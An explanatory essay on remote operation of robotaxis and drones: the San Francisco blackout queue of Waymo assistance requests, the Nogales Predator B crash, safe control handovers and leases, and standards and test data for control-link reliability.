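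Nobody has cleanly separated the delays caused by a shortage of agents from those caused by the failing link. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. According to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a Waymo spokesperson initially blamed the delays partly on local connectivity, but in its January filing the company attributed the slow replies to the volume of requests. The two problems can also make each other worse, since an agent waiting for a frozen picture to recover can't help anyone else.

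### Seventy people and one dark city

A system can keep up for five hours and then fall behind within minutes if requests start arriving faster than its agents can clear them. If 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, together they can clear 140 requests a minute. They can keep up with 130 arrivals a minute, but at 200 the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes it reaches 600, and a new request will wait more than four minutes.

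The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests then drop to 100 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it. That could partly explain why most of the city's reports came after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, though cars returning to their depots also had to cross dark junctions.

These numbers are invented except for the 70 agents, which is the company's figure for February 2026, not for the night of the blackout. The calculation also ignores the fact that a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If each of 829 cars sent a request after every four minutes of driving, the queue would level off with about 270 cars stopped and a total response time of just under two minutes. The limited fleet size keeps the queue from growing forever, but only because a third of the cars are stopped and obstructing traffic.

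A blackout also removes the usual advantage of a shared pool of agents, because hundreds of cars need the same help at once. The order in which agents respond then matters. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require freeing particular cars first. If agents answered requests in order of arrival, they might try to help a car that was still blocked.

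With 200 requests a minute, the company could avoid a backlog by having 100 agents on duty, cutting the average time per answer to 21 seconds, or reducing requests by 30%. Extra agents are expensive to keep for a rare emergency, and answering faster makes mistakes more likely, so reducing requests looks most practical.

Waymo has mostly taken that approach. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets its cars cross junctions with dead traffic lights with fewer confirmation requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about these lights suddenly increase. In its December post, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

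At a hearing on 2 March, the company also described better staffing during major incidents, more training for hotline dispatchers and a way of ranking problems by urgency. Its representatives would not tell the city's supervisors how many staff it had added, how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when its capacity would increase. Without this information, outsiders can't check whether the new measures would be enough in a larger emergency, such as an earthquake.

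Zoox limits demand more directly. It told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will put fewer robotaxis on the road, bring in more agents or transfer sessions to another centre if necessary. Taking cars out of service works less well during a surge than before one, because the cars still have to get off the street. Missy Cummings, who also worked on the study of how often software should ask operators for approval, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

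### Who can afford to wait

Human authorisation is practical when the machine has minutes to spare. The drone approaching a storm had eight minutes, so even a four-minute queue would leave its operator time to choose a route. A car that needs to brake within two seconds can't wait for approval. In cases between these, the designer must add the network delay, the operator's thinking time and the longest plausible queue, then compare the total with the time before waiting becomes harmful. A company that tests its approval system only on a quiet day will underestimate the queue.

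The San Francisco incident complicates the view that the human only advises. Waymo's software kept control authority over the steering and brakes throughout, yet some cars behaved as if they needed permission to cross a dark junction. The company says that in normal conditions the software usually resolves a question before an agent answers it, but evidently this didn't happen often enough that evening. The response times above are a strong argument for leaving the driving to the software, because the car then doesn't depend on a slow human in a near-collision. But this keeps the car moving only if the software will also proceed without a reply.

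Designs that shift control to whichever party can act better should include the operator's response time in the human delay, as well as network latency. The drone software of Tabassum and colleagues waits for its pilot if there is more time than the expected delay. With the figures in the table above, that delay would be 0.25 seconds if the designer counted only the network and 5.25 seconds with the person included. If vehicles share a pool of operators, the delay also depends on the current queue, which the control centre could send to every vehicle. A car facing a four-minute wait could then pull over early, choose a street with working lights, or decide for itself.

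A car that decides for itself acts without the check its designers thought it needed. Suppose one in 1,000 confirmation requests would have ended with the agent telling the car not to go. Dropping 1,000 requests would then save more than eight hours of agents' time and allow one bad crossing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often agents say no and how much traffic is coming the other way when they do.

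## Who is in control during a handover?

When a car stops, a remote operator drives it past an obstacle, and the car then drives on by itself, control authority passes over the link twice. Each transfer can fail in two ways. The old holder may give up control before the new one has taken it, leaving nobody in control, or both may act as though they have control and steer against each other.

Both failures also occur in aircraft with a crew on board. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot and the autopilot gave opposing commands until the aircraft crashed. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) gives an example of the opposite failure, in which the autopilot disconnects itself without the crew knowing, so nobody is flying. A remote operator is more exposed to both failures because information about who has control must also cross the unreliable link.

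### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the Mexican border with a Predator B drone. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station in Sierra Vista, Arizona, that had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other, but the pilot could move to the camera console if his own failed.

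One lever on each console changed its function with the console's job:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so a pilot who switched consoles without first moving it would shut down the engine. To prevent this, the checklist required the pilot to match the two consoles' levers before switching, with a pilot in each seat ready to switch back.

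Shortly after the pilot began his second shift at 3 am, one of his screens went blank and came back with frozen data. He asked the agent to move, phoned his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp, and switched consoles without using the checklist. He later told investigators that he had been in a "hurry". The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) includes the recorded times:

- 03:32:57: control passes to the camera console.
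- 03:32:58: the lever is in the stop position.
- 03:33:01: an engine-out warning appears on a lower display.
- 03:35:03: the station loses all data and video from the aircraft.

The crew therefore had about two minutes to work out what was wrong. The pilot could see the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The upper display on the camera console didn't show engine data, because camera operators had no use for it. The lower display mixed the engine warning with several others, and every fault set off the same tone. The technician heard the tone and thought a satellite link had dropped out.

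According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had frozen too. It was actually working, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. He had control but believed he didn't, which is a variant of the failure in which nobody is in control.

The crew then switched off the ground transmitter to start the aircraft's lost-link routine, in which it was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course. Without engine power, it kept descending until it was below the ground antenna's line of sight. The instructor arrived, saw that the levers were in the wrong positions and tried to restore contact, but it was too late. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house and injured nobody.

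The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor in the station. CBP had let him fly only on the condition that an instructor was present. Other findings make the mistake less surprising. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed that he had not completed the handover exercises, either on the ground or in the air. In July 2004, a similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard lost its engine after the same kind of handover, but its crew restarted it.

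The consoles had also frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the accident. Staff usually restarted them. That evening the technician had instead fixed the fault by swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles, and the NTSB warned that such a swap may just move the problem to the backup.

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP. It asked the agency to have the system changed so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident, and to provide distinct warnings ranked by urgency. It also asked CBP to find out why the consoles froze, train pilots properly in emergency procedures and keep a backup pilot available.

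The NTSB knew of a proposed change that would block the transfer until the levers matched, but CBP and General Atomics had not released enough detail for it to judge the design. Such a block seems more dependable than better training alone, because it still works when the pilot is in a hurry.

### A handover step by step

Suppose that the pilot at station A wants to pass a drone to a pilot at station B, some hundreds of kilometres away. A sound procedure would have six steps:

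1. *Offer.* A lists the functions on offer, such as steering and route but not the camera, and gives a time at which the offer lapses.
2. *Readiness.* B's computer tests its link to the drone. B's pilot then states the drone's position, height, fuel, faults and next planned turn. This is a better test than asking "Ready?", because it checks the pilot's *situation awareness*, meaning an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.
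3. *Matching.* B sets its levers and autopilot modes to the drone's current settings. The drone compares them and refuses the transfer if any differ.
4. *Transfer.* At a single moment, the drone stops accepting commands from A and starts accepting them from B.
5. *Acknowledgement.* B makes a small, harmless change, such as a turn of one degree, checks that the drone responds and that the engine readings are normal, and tells A that it has control.
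6. *Release.* A has stayed ready to take the drone back until now. It gives up that right and its pilot can leave.

The order of the last steps matters most. If A's pilot leaves at the moment of transfer and B's test turn then produces no response, nobody is ready to help.

At Nogales the same person gave and received control, so there was no second pilot to notice the lever's position. Matching the controls on the two consoles before the switch would have prevented the shutdown, and checking the engine readings might have revealed it within seconds. Switching back might not have helped, because the original console was frozen. But a mobile control station nearby had been running for the whole flight, and the crew could have transferred control there if a pilot had already been sitting in it.

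### Between stations, to the software and back

The six steps need a different emphasis when one of the parties is a computer.

When control passes between two stations, the receiving pilot can get the aircraft's settings from the data link. The departing pilot has to pass on what the data doesn't contain, such as a promise to an air traffic controller or a suspicion about a sensor. The Nogales pilot was briefed when he took over from a colleague at 3 am, and that handover went normally, but an unplanned handover half an hour later went wrong.

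When a human hands control to software, the software already has the sensor data and can start in a fraction of a second. The difficult part of the readiness check is determining whether it can cope with the scene. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that meets roadworks its software can't handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the link degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the software can't safely take over because it wasn't designed for those conditions. Nobody is then in control, a situation the paper calls an undefined state.

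When software hands control to a human, the operator needs much longer to get ready than software does, because the operator has to study the scene first. Matching the operator's controls to the car's is also harder because the car's settings keep changing. Suppose the car is rounding a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 50 km/h while the remote operator's steering wheel is centred. If the car starts to follow that wheel, it straightens up and is about a metre off its line after one second. To prevent this, either a motor has to turn the operator's wheel to the car's current steering angle before the transfer, or the transfer has to wait until the car is on a straight road or has stopped.

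*A review and framework of Control Authority Transitions in automated driving* classifies transitions by who starts them and who has control afterwards. In each case, the answer is the driver or the automated system, which gives four types. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Task Allocation And Control Transitions In Autonomous Driving System Operations*, keep both criteria and add the context that triggers the transition and whether it succeeds. They apply the scheme to remote operators, safety drivers and ordinary drivers.

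Their questions are useful for cases outside road transport too:

| Transition | Who started it | Who had control afterwards | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales pilot changes consoles | Pilot | The same pilot, at the other console | Frozen screen | Failure: the engine stopped |
| Nogales crew cuts the link | Crew | The aircraft's software | Belief that the second console had frozen | Failure: the software had no engine power |
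| Car calls for help at roadworks | The car's software | Remote operator | Scene the software can't handle | Success, if the link holds |

Recording success or failure is the most valuable addition. Classified only by its initiator and its new holder, the Nogales switch would be listed as a pilot taking control, which is true but leaves out what went wrong. The scheme still has two gaps for remote operation. It has no obvious place for a switch from one human to another, because its types contrast a human with an automated system. And, as Brettin and colleagues point out, Correa-Jullian and colleagues concentrate on mode changes in normal operation and leave out the loss of the connection.

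Frequent switching creates more opportunities for these failures. A vehicle that always does the driving has no driving handovers, but one that shifts control to whichever party can act better might have dozens a day. If one transfer in 10,000 went wrong, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each making 20 transfers a day, would have two failures a day on average. Switching is worthwhile only if the benefit of having the better party in control outweighs the harm from these failures.

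### Two generals and one steering wheel

The two ends can't settle who has control by adding more acknowledgement and release messages, because any message may be lost. The Two Generals problem, a standard thought experiment in computer science, proves this.

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy valley. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. One general sends "Attack at dawn". He won't attack until he knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. But the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so he wants a confirmation of that as well, and so on.

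Sending more messages doesn't help. To prove this, suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and consider the case in which it succeeds with the fewest delivered messages.

1. The general who sent the last of those messages gets no answer to it, so he can't tell whether it arrived. He will attack either way.
2. The other general must therefore also attack if that message goes missing, or the sender would attack alone.
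3. Both would then attack without the last message, so the plan could have succeeded with one fewer. This contradicts the assumption that the number was already the smallest possible.

The only escape is a plan that needs no messages, in which case the generals would attack without having agreed on anything.

A car's software and a remote driver face the same problem as the generals. The software should stop steering only if the driver has started, and the driver should start only if the software has stopped. The driver sends "I'm taking over" and the car replies "You have control", but the software can't tell whether the reply arrived. If it stops steering anyway, nobody may be steering, but if it waits for confirmation, the driver may already be turning a wheel that has no effect.

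Repeating a message makes a misunderstanding unlikely but doesn't rule it out. If the link loses 10% of messages, each independently of the others, all five copies of a message will be lost about once in 100,000 times. But a tunnel or a failed antenna can block all five copies at once, and it matters most who is in control when that happens.

### Control on a lease

The proof rules out certainty about who has control at both ends of the link at once, but not at one end. A single computer on the vehicle selects whose commands reach the steering, so its information about who has control is always correct. Only the remote operator can be mistaken, so designers can aim to keep those mistakes short and harmless instead of trying to guarantee agreement.

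Usually, something on board (typically the vehicle's own software) holds control by default, and the operator receives control as a *lease*, a grant that expires after a fixed time unless the operator's station renews it. The idea comes from distributed computing, where a lease stops a crashed machine from keeping exclusive access to a shared file forever.

Suppose a lease lasts one second, the station asks for a renewal every 0.2 seconds and messages take 0.1 seconds each way.

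1. At 0.0 seconds the station asks for control.
2. At 0.1 seconds the car receives the request and grants a lease that runs until 1.1 seconds.
3. At 0.2 seconds the station receives the grant. It counts the lease from the moment it asked, so it will stop at 1.0 seconds.
4. The link then fails in both directions, and no renewal gets through.
5. At 1.0 seconds the station tells the operator that control has gone and stops sending commands.
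6. At 1.1 seconds the car's software takes over.

The station's timer always counts from an earlier moment than the car's, so the operator gives up control before the software takes it back. They can't both act as if they have control, even though neither receives a message that the link has failed. The two clocks needn't show the same time, because each side measures only a duration, but they must run at nearly the same speed. A careful designer makes the station stop slightly early to allow for any difference.

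This arrangement leaves a short period with nobody in control. In the example, that period lasts only 0.1 seconds, but the car receives no new commands from the time the link fails, at 0.2 seconds, until the software takes over. At 50 km/h, it travels about 12 metres in that time. A shorter lease reduces that distance, but brief dropouts will then end the lease more often.

A fault in only one direction is harder to handle. Suppose the car still receives messages from the station, but the station stops receiving messages from the car after 0.2 seconds. The station keeps sending renewal requests, gets no replies and gives up control at 1.0 seconds. The car received its last request at 0.9 seconds, so it treats the operator as being in control until 1.9 seconds. Nobody is driving for 0.9 seconds. The station can shorten this gap by sending a release when it gives up control. Since that direction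 still works, the car should receive the release at 1.1 seconds.

Leases also solve a problem in the authority model of Mercier and colleagues. If two parties both have access to the steering but neither may take it from the other, each has to wait for the other to release it. Mercier and colleagues treat this as cooperation, which it is as long as both can communicate. If the link fails, the wait could last forever without a lease that expires.

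This arrangement works only if the default holder can do something useful with the control it gets back. At the roadworks, an expired lease returns the car to software that had already requested help. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that remote operators should work only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the link, using an on-board system built solely for that purpose. They argue that backup networks can't replace this system because the vehicle's maker has no influence over the cellular towers.

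They also admit that a vehicle with this ability is in effect highly automated, since it has no human to fall back on. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to use remote operators because the software wasn't good enough, but it seems right, at least for vehicles moving at speed in traffic. A slow delivery robot on a pavement can probably use much simpler software.

At Nogales, the default holder had authority but too little ability. When the crew cut the link, the aircraft's software took control as intended and began following its lost-link course. But according to the NTSB, the software couldn't operate the fuel valve and so couldn't restart the engine. The aircraft had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power, which removed the other way someone on the ground might have helped. One recommendation was to provide a way to restart the engine without the line-of-sight link,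 using either the aircraft's own software or a backup satellite connection.

### When the operator doesn't let go

A lease prevents double control only if the vehicle waits for it to expire. Sometimes the vehicle has a good reason to take control back early, and the operator may then keep steering.

In the first experiment by Mercier and colleagues, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the engineering school ISAE, 10 of 14 remote operators did so while their ground robot tried to drive home.

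The group's controller, the software that detects such conflicts, first searches for a plan that satisfies both parties without changing who has authority over what. If it finds none, it tries changing that authority, for example by letting the robot take back the steering when the operator drives too close to an obstacle. If that fails too, it drops one of the mission's goals.

For the second experiment, the researchers kept the scenario and equipment and recruited 12 participants. This time the controller was meant to change the operator's behaviour instead of the robot's. For four seconds, it replaced the panoramic video that the operator was concentrating on with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base".

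| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 12 |
| How the robot announced the change | Battery icon, mode label and a short text | The same signs, plus a message in place of the video |
| Looked at all three signs | 1 | 12 |
| Response | 4 understood the conflict, after 6 to 35 seconds | 10 gave up control at once |

The difference is large for such small groups, although the two experiments involved different people and the researchers measured slightly different things. The two participants who held on kept some control for 26 and 50 seconds. Both said they had understood the conflict but thought they had time before the battery ran out. The message had cleared up their confusion, but they still disagreed with the system, and a better display can't resolve that disagreement.

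*Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008), an earlier paper by the same group, classifies conflicts by who disrupts a plan and whose plan is disrupted, which helps explain why the remedies differ. At Nogales the operator broke a procedure, so the natural remedy is a lock that enforces it. In the experiments the robot overrode the operator, so the operator needed an explanation.

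Hiding the video is a drastic way to get someone's attention, but it did no harm here because the robot was driving itself home. If a remote driver still had control of a car at 50 km/h, the car would travel about 56 metres in those four seconds while the driver couldn't see the road. The software must therefore confirm that it has taken over before it blanks the screen.

*Safe transitions between driver and automated driving system* seems to contradict these results. It analyses the risks of mode confusion, a stuck transition and an "unfair" transition (presumably one that the receiver hasn't properly accepted) in a highly automated car with a driver on board. In its worked example, safety requirements on a control's sensor and lock are enough, and the displays need none. But that driver can feel the car brake or turn, while a remote operator whose commands no longer have any effect may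 notice only that the picture moves in an unexpected way.

A control station can use its own timer to detect when the lease runs out. It can then disable the steering wheel and notify the operator that the car's software is taking over, without waiting for a message from the car. If the car takes control back before the lease runs out, it still has to send the explanation over the link.

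## How reliable can the control link be made?

A one-second lease on the steering expires whenever the link is down for a second, so the number of unplanned handovers depends on how often the link fails and for how long. Aviation regulators quantify such failures based on what an operation needs, and let engineers choose the radio.

### Four measures

The method began with conversations between air traffic controllers and crewed aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sorted these exchanges into types of Required Communication Performance (RCP), described in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties* (Pang, Kendall and Clarke, 2025). The types run from RCP10 to RCP400, and the number is the time allowed in seconds. Controllers need RCP10 when two aircraft are getting too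 close. A pilot's message lasts 2.6 seconds on average and a controller's 3.8, so speech takes up 6.4 of the ten seconds, leaving no time to repeat a garbled instruction.

JARUS, a group of national regulators, adapted the idea to drones in 2016 as Required C2 Link Performance. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025), which considers adopting the scheme for lower-risk drone flights, quotes its four measures, which are availability, continuity, integrity and *transaction time*. Transaction time is the longest an exchange may take before the person who began it should try something else. JARUS gives it two values, a nominal time that 95% of exchanges should meet and a later expiration time. An exchange that finishes too late counts against continuity even if nothing interrupted it. JARUS expresses integrity as the probability of an undetected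 error, so a smaller number is better.

The drone approaching a storm could wait seven minutes for an operator's answer, but a remote driver's steering command is useless after a fraction of a second. The same satellite link might therefore be reliable enough for the drone but not for the driver.

Pang and colleagues propose combining transaction time, continuity and availability into a single score, *communicability*, defined as availability × e^(−(1 − availability) × (message length + latency)). The formula includes availability but not the length of outages. For a one-minute message, it gives about 94% for both links from the introduction, one with a single 86-second outage a day and the other with 86 one-second dropouts. That is right for the link with many dropouts, but the link with one long outage would carry the message about 99.8% of the time. When time is in seconds, the formula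 in effect assumes that outages last about one second.

### Annex 10, Volume VI

ICAO's standards for the control link are in Annex 10, Volume VI, of its founding convention. According to ICAO's *Introduction to the First Version of Annex 10, Volume VI* (2023), its council adopted the volume on 1 March 2021, and the volume applies from 26 November 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) reproduces the text as a national standard.

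The volume describes three states of the link. In the nominal state, the remote pilot can manage the flight safely and in time. An interruption begins when the link is missing, intermittent, too slow or not trustworthy enough. If the link recovers within a set period, called the *lost C2 link decision time*, the system returns to the nominal state. Otherwise it enters the lost link state, which only the remote pilot can end. If the decision time is five seconds, for example, a signal that comes back after six doesn't restore normal control by itself. This prevents an intermittent signal from repeatedly switching the aircraft in and out of its lost-link routine.

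A link can therefore count as lost while messages are still getting through. The volume similarly distinguishes the *coverage area*, where the aircraft can receive the service at all, from the smaller *service area*, where the quality delivered matches the quality the operation requires. The aircraft and control station have to stay inside the service area, and ICAO recommends drawing its edge with a margin for the worst expected signal fading. Before a handover, the receiving station must confirm that its own link meets the required quality, which is already part of the readiness step in a sound handover.

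The volume sets no figures for any of this, requiring only that the decision time suit the airspace and that the quality of the link be "commensurate" with safe operation. The chapters on particular satellite and ground radio systems contain only the words "to be developed". In July 2023, ICAO was still working on its own version of required link performance, including a limit on the length of interruptions, according to a progress report in the ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023).

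### Three seconds in 100,000 hours

RTCA, an American standards body for aviation electronics, has gone further in its standard DO-377. The current edition, *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems* (2023), is 1,058 pages long. Tolpegin's *Why RTCA DO-377 Compliance Is Essential to Advanced Air Mobility* reproduces some of the standard's figures, citing the preceding edition. Tolpegin is chief executive of AURA, which sells control links, but the figures are RTCA's.

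The main requirement is a 0.99999 probability per flight hour that the link has no interruption longer than three seconds, which seems to allow one longer interruption in 100,000 flight hours. On the ground and in airspace without a control tower, the figure is one in 1,000. The chance of an undetected error must stay below one in ten million per flight hour. One-way latency must be under a second for most functions, but under 0.155 seconds for the pilot's voice conversations with air traffic control.

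The three-second limit makes the standard much stricter than an ordinary requirement of 99.999% availability. A link that drops out for 3.6 seconds once every 100 hours is available 99.999% of the time, but it exceeds the limit 1,000 times as often as the standard allows.

### Three links over a lake in Montana

On 8 October 2024, the equipment maker uAvionix flew a light aircraft round Flathead Lake in Montana with three radios on board. One was a line-of-sight radio in the C band, a set of frequencies around 5 GHz, with one ground station on a hill. The second used the LTE mobile phone network, and the third used Starlink's satellites. Software at each end received on all three and selected the best one. A crew flew the aircraft, a Cessna 182, while a ground station exchanged data with a drone autopilot in the baggage compartment. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in Challenging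 Terrain* (2024), a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these results for about 4.3 hours of flying:

| Link | Availability | Continuity | Average latency | Time without valid data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-band radio | 90.19% | 84.54% | 25 ms | Almost 40 min |
| LTE | 97.37% | 96.75% | About 1 s | Just over 8 min |
| Starlink | 98.51% | 98.18% | Under 100 ms when stable | 4.5 min |
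| All three | 99.98% | 99.97% | | 3 s |

The C-band result is weak evidence about C-band radios in general, because uAvionix had permission for only one ground station and placed it so that the aircraft would fly out of its coverage. LTE had frequent short outages, which the company attributes to masts whose antennas serve people on the ground. The Starlink terminal had a clear view of the sky, and the crew tried to keep the aircraft's bank angle below 20 degrees.

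uAvionix claims that every radio exceeded the 99.9% that safety-critical aviation often demands. By its own figures none of them did, and only the combination passed. The test was also lenient, because a link became "unavailable" only after 15 seconds without data. The three seconds in the last row are time beyond that allowance, so at some point the aircraft apparently received nothing usable on any link for more than 15 seconds. RTCA's figure allows one interruption of more than three seconds in 100,000 hours, and this system had at least one in about four.

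Even a day without interruptions would have been weak evidence that the link met such a standard. To show with 95% confidence that long interruptions happen no more than once in 100,000 hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours of flying without one, or 34 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers therefore have to calculate a combined system's reliability from that of its parts, and the result depends heavily on one assumption.

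### What a second link buys

Suppose two links are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. A third link of the same quality would reduce that to about half a minute.

But some failures hit both links. Let *p* be the share of time that each link is down and *β* the share of that downtime with a common cause. Then both are down for roughly

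*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

of the time. With *p* = 1% and *β* = 10%, the common causes contribute 0.1% and the coincidences only 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year.

| Arrangement | Time with no link, per year |
|---|---|
| Two links, independent | 53 minutes |
| Two links, a tenth of failures shared | 9.5 hours |
| Three links, a tenth of failures shared by all | 8.8 hours |
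| Two links, a twentieth of failures shared | 5.2 hours |

Once common causes dominate, a third link saves only about 40 minutes a year, whereas halving the shared failures saves more than four hours.

If the three links in the Montana flights had failed independently, all three would have been unavailable at once for 0.0038% of the time, or about 0.6 seconds. The measured figure was about five times that. The difference is in the expected direction, but the outage was so brief that chance could explain it.

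Common causes take several forms:

- *The aircraft's position.* Bretmersky and Smith analysed NASA flight tests of a line-of-sight control radio for the effect of terrain that blocks the signal. A ridge that hides a ground station may also hide the nearest phone mast. A steep turn can put the aircraft's own body between an antenna and the other end of the link, one of the conditions for which EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants the crew to get a warning.
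- *Power cuts.* The San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile networks, so a car with SIM cards from two operators could have lost both.
- *Space weather.* Pang and colleagues note that solar activity badly affects both shortwave radio and satellite links north of 82 degrees, and flights there may have to divert or land.
- *The vehicle itself.* The engine failure near Nogales cost the drone both its satellite link and its line of sight to the ground antenna.
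- *Shared wiring on the ground.* A typical link is a chain of radio, core network and internet provider. If two radios both depend on a provider that is down 0.1% of the time, the control station will lose the aircraft for almost nine hours a year, however good the radios are.

A jammer can also block several links on purpose.

Designers can make simultaneous failures less likely by combining links with different weaknesses. According to a comparison by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, 4G coverage is wide but has gaps in remote areas and works only up to about 120 metres above the ground. Broadband satellites cover those areas but can be less reliable in heavy rain. Older mobile satellite services work well in rain but can't carry much data. A low-flying drone might therefore use 4G for video and an L-band satellite terminal for basic commands.

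The spare link also has to take over quickly. The Montana system received on all its links at once, so it had no connection to set up when one failed, but it did not use latency to choose between them. On one flight it switched to LTE while the satellite link seemed faster. ICAO's volume recommends keeping such switches to a minimum, and requires that the pilot have enough information before each one to confirm that the new link is adequate.

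### How many lost commands a vehicle can tolerate

Even a working link loses some messages. In an unstable vehicle, a small disturbance grows unless something corrects it, as when a drone starts to tip over. Control theory gives an exact limit on how many messages the link to such a vehicle can lose.

Suppose a disturbance grows by a factor *a* between one command and the next. A command that arrives cancels the error, except for whatever new disturbance the wind has added. The link loses each command with probability *p*, independently of the others. After *n* losses in a row the error is *a*ⁿ times as large, so its square is *a*²ⁿ times as large, and the chance of *n* losses in a row is *p*ⁿ. The average squared error is therefore proportional to

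1 + *pa*² + (*pa*²)² + (*pa*²)³ + …

This sum is finite only if *pa*² is less than 1, so the loss rate must be below 1/*a*². Engineers call a system that meets this condition mean-square stable. Packing several future commands into each message doesn't remove the limit, because the sender can't predict the next gusts.

If a disturbance doubles every second and the operator sends a command every half-second, *a*² is 2 and the link can lose up to 50% of the commands. With a command every 0.1 seconds, *a*² is about 1.15 and the limit rises to 87%, because the vehicle has more chances to receive a correction before the error grows much.

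Control gets much worse before the loss rate reaches those limits. The sum equals 1/(1 − *pa*²). With a command every half-second, the average squared error is five times that of a perfect link when 40% of commands are lost, and 50 times when 49% are lost.

Real losses come in bursts, which is a more serious problem. If a link sends ten commands a second and loses half of them independently, the chance of losing any given run of 20 is about one in a million. But an aircraft that flies behind a ridge for two seconds loses all 20 commands sent in that time. The disturbance grows fourfold during a two-second outage and would grow about 1,000-fold during a ten-second one. Sending commands more often during the outage doesn't help, because none of them arrive.

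Pang and colleagues model outages as having the same chance of ending at every moment, which makes short outages more common than long ones. Under that model, the condition no longer depends on how many commands the link loses overall. For a disturbance that doubles every second, the average outage has to be shorter than about 0.72 seconds. A link with one outage a day, lasting one second on average, is available almost 99.999% of the time but still doesn't meet the condition, because a few of its outages last long enough for the error to become enormous, although in practice the drone would crash before the error grew that large.

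For this reason, designers keep stabilisation on board. A flight controller wired to its sensors and motors can correct a tilt hundreds of times a second and loses almost no signals. Once it has damped the disturbances, the errors left for the remote pilot no longer double. If *a* is less than 1, these errors shrink by themselves, and the limit 1/*a*² is above 100%. The link can then drop many heading commands in a row and the aircraft will stay level, though it may fly a long way in the wrong direction.

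A stable aircraft can still fail to go where the pilot wants. Pang and colleagues simulated a remotely piloted F-16 fighter that had to pass two waypoints while they varied the latency and availability of the link. The aircraft succeeded less often as the link got slower or less available. At certain latencies, it circled a waypoint forever even though the link never dropped out, and a slightly longer or shorter delay could prevent this. A designer who tested only a few latencies might easily miss the bad ones.

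### Better links or less need for them

Companies that build links argue that regulators will allow large remotely piloted aircraft among other traffic only if pilots can always reach their aircraft. Tolpegin wants networks that let remote pilots "stay in constant control". His company has its own radio frequencies, and Warwick reports in *UAS C2 Link Standard Anticipates BVLOS Rollout* that RTCA has issued a standard for the airborne radios that would use them. Dedicated frequencies remove one weakness of the public phone network, which is that aircraft have to share it with everybody on the ground.

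Others want vehicles that can stay safe without the link. Brettin and colleagues argued that backup networks can't replace an on-board system that brings a car to a safe state. ICAO partly agrees. Its draft rules, as the ITU document describes them, require an aircraft that has lost its link to follow a predictable programmed route. They also require automatic collision avoidance that works without the link, unless the pilot's duty to avoid collisions can be met in another way.

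One aircraft can use both approaches. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Reliable Robotics Advances Safety-Critical UAS Datalinks* (2026) describes a company that is automating a Cessna Caravan cargo plane and also combining satellite links with ground radios near airports. The disagreement is about which approach should provide the next improvement.

By a rough estimate, improving the on-board software reduces danger more than adding a third link. The rate of dangerous situations is roughly the rate at which the vehicle needs help, multiplied by the chance that the link is down, multiplied by the chance that the software can't cope alone. In the example with shared failures, a third link lowers the chance that the link is down by only about 7%. Software that can handle nine out of ten cases where the vehicle needs help and the link is down cuts the rate of dangerous situations by 90%.

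Multiplying the terms assumes that they are unrelated, and often they aren't. The San Francisco blackout both increased the requests from Waymo's cars and disrupted the networks that carried them. A storm can likewise force an aircraft off its route and weaken its satellite signal. On-board software is therefore most useful if it can handle the situations that also tend to break the link, and a designer who tests it only in good weather won't learn whether it can.

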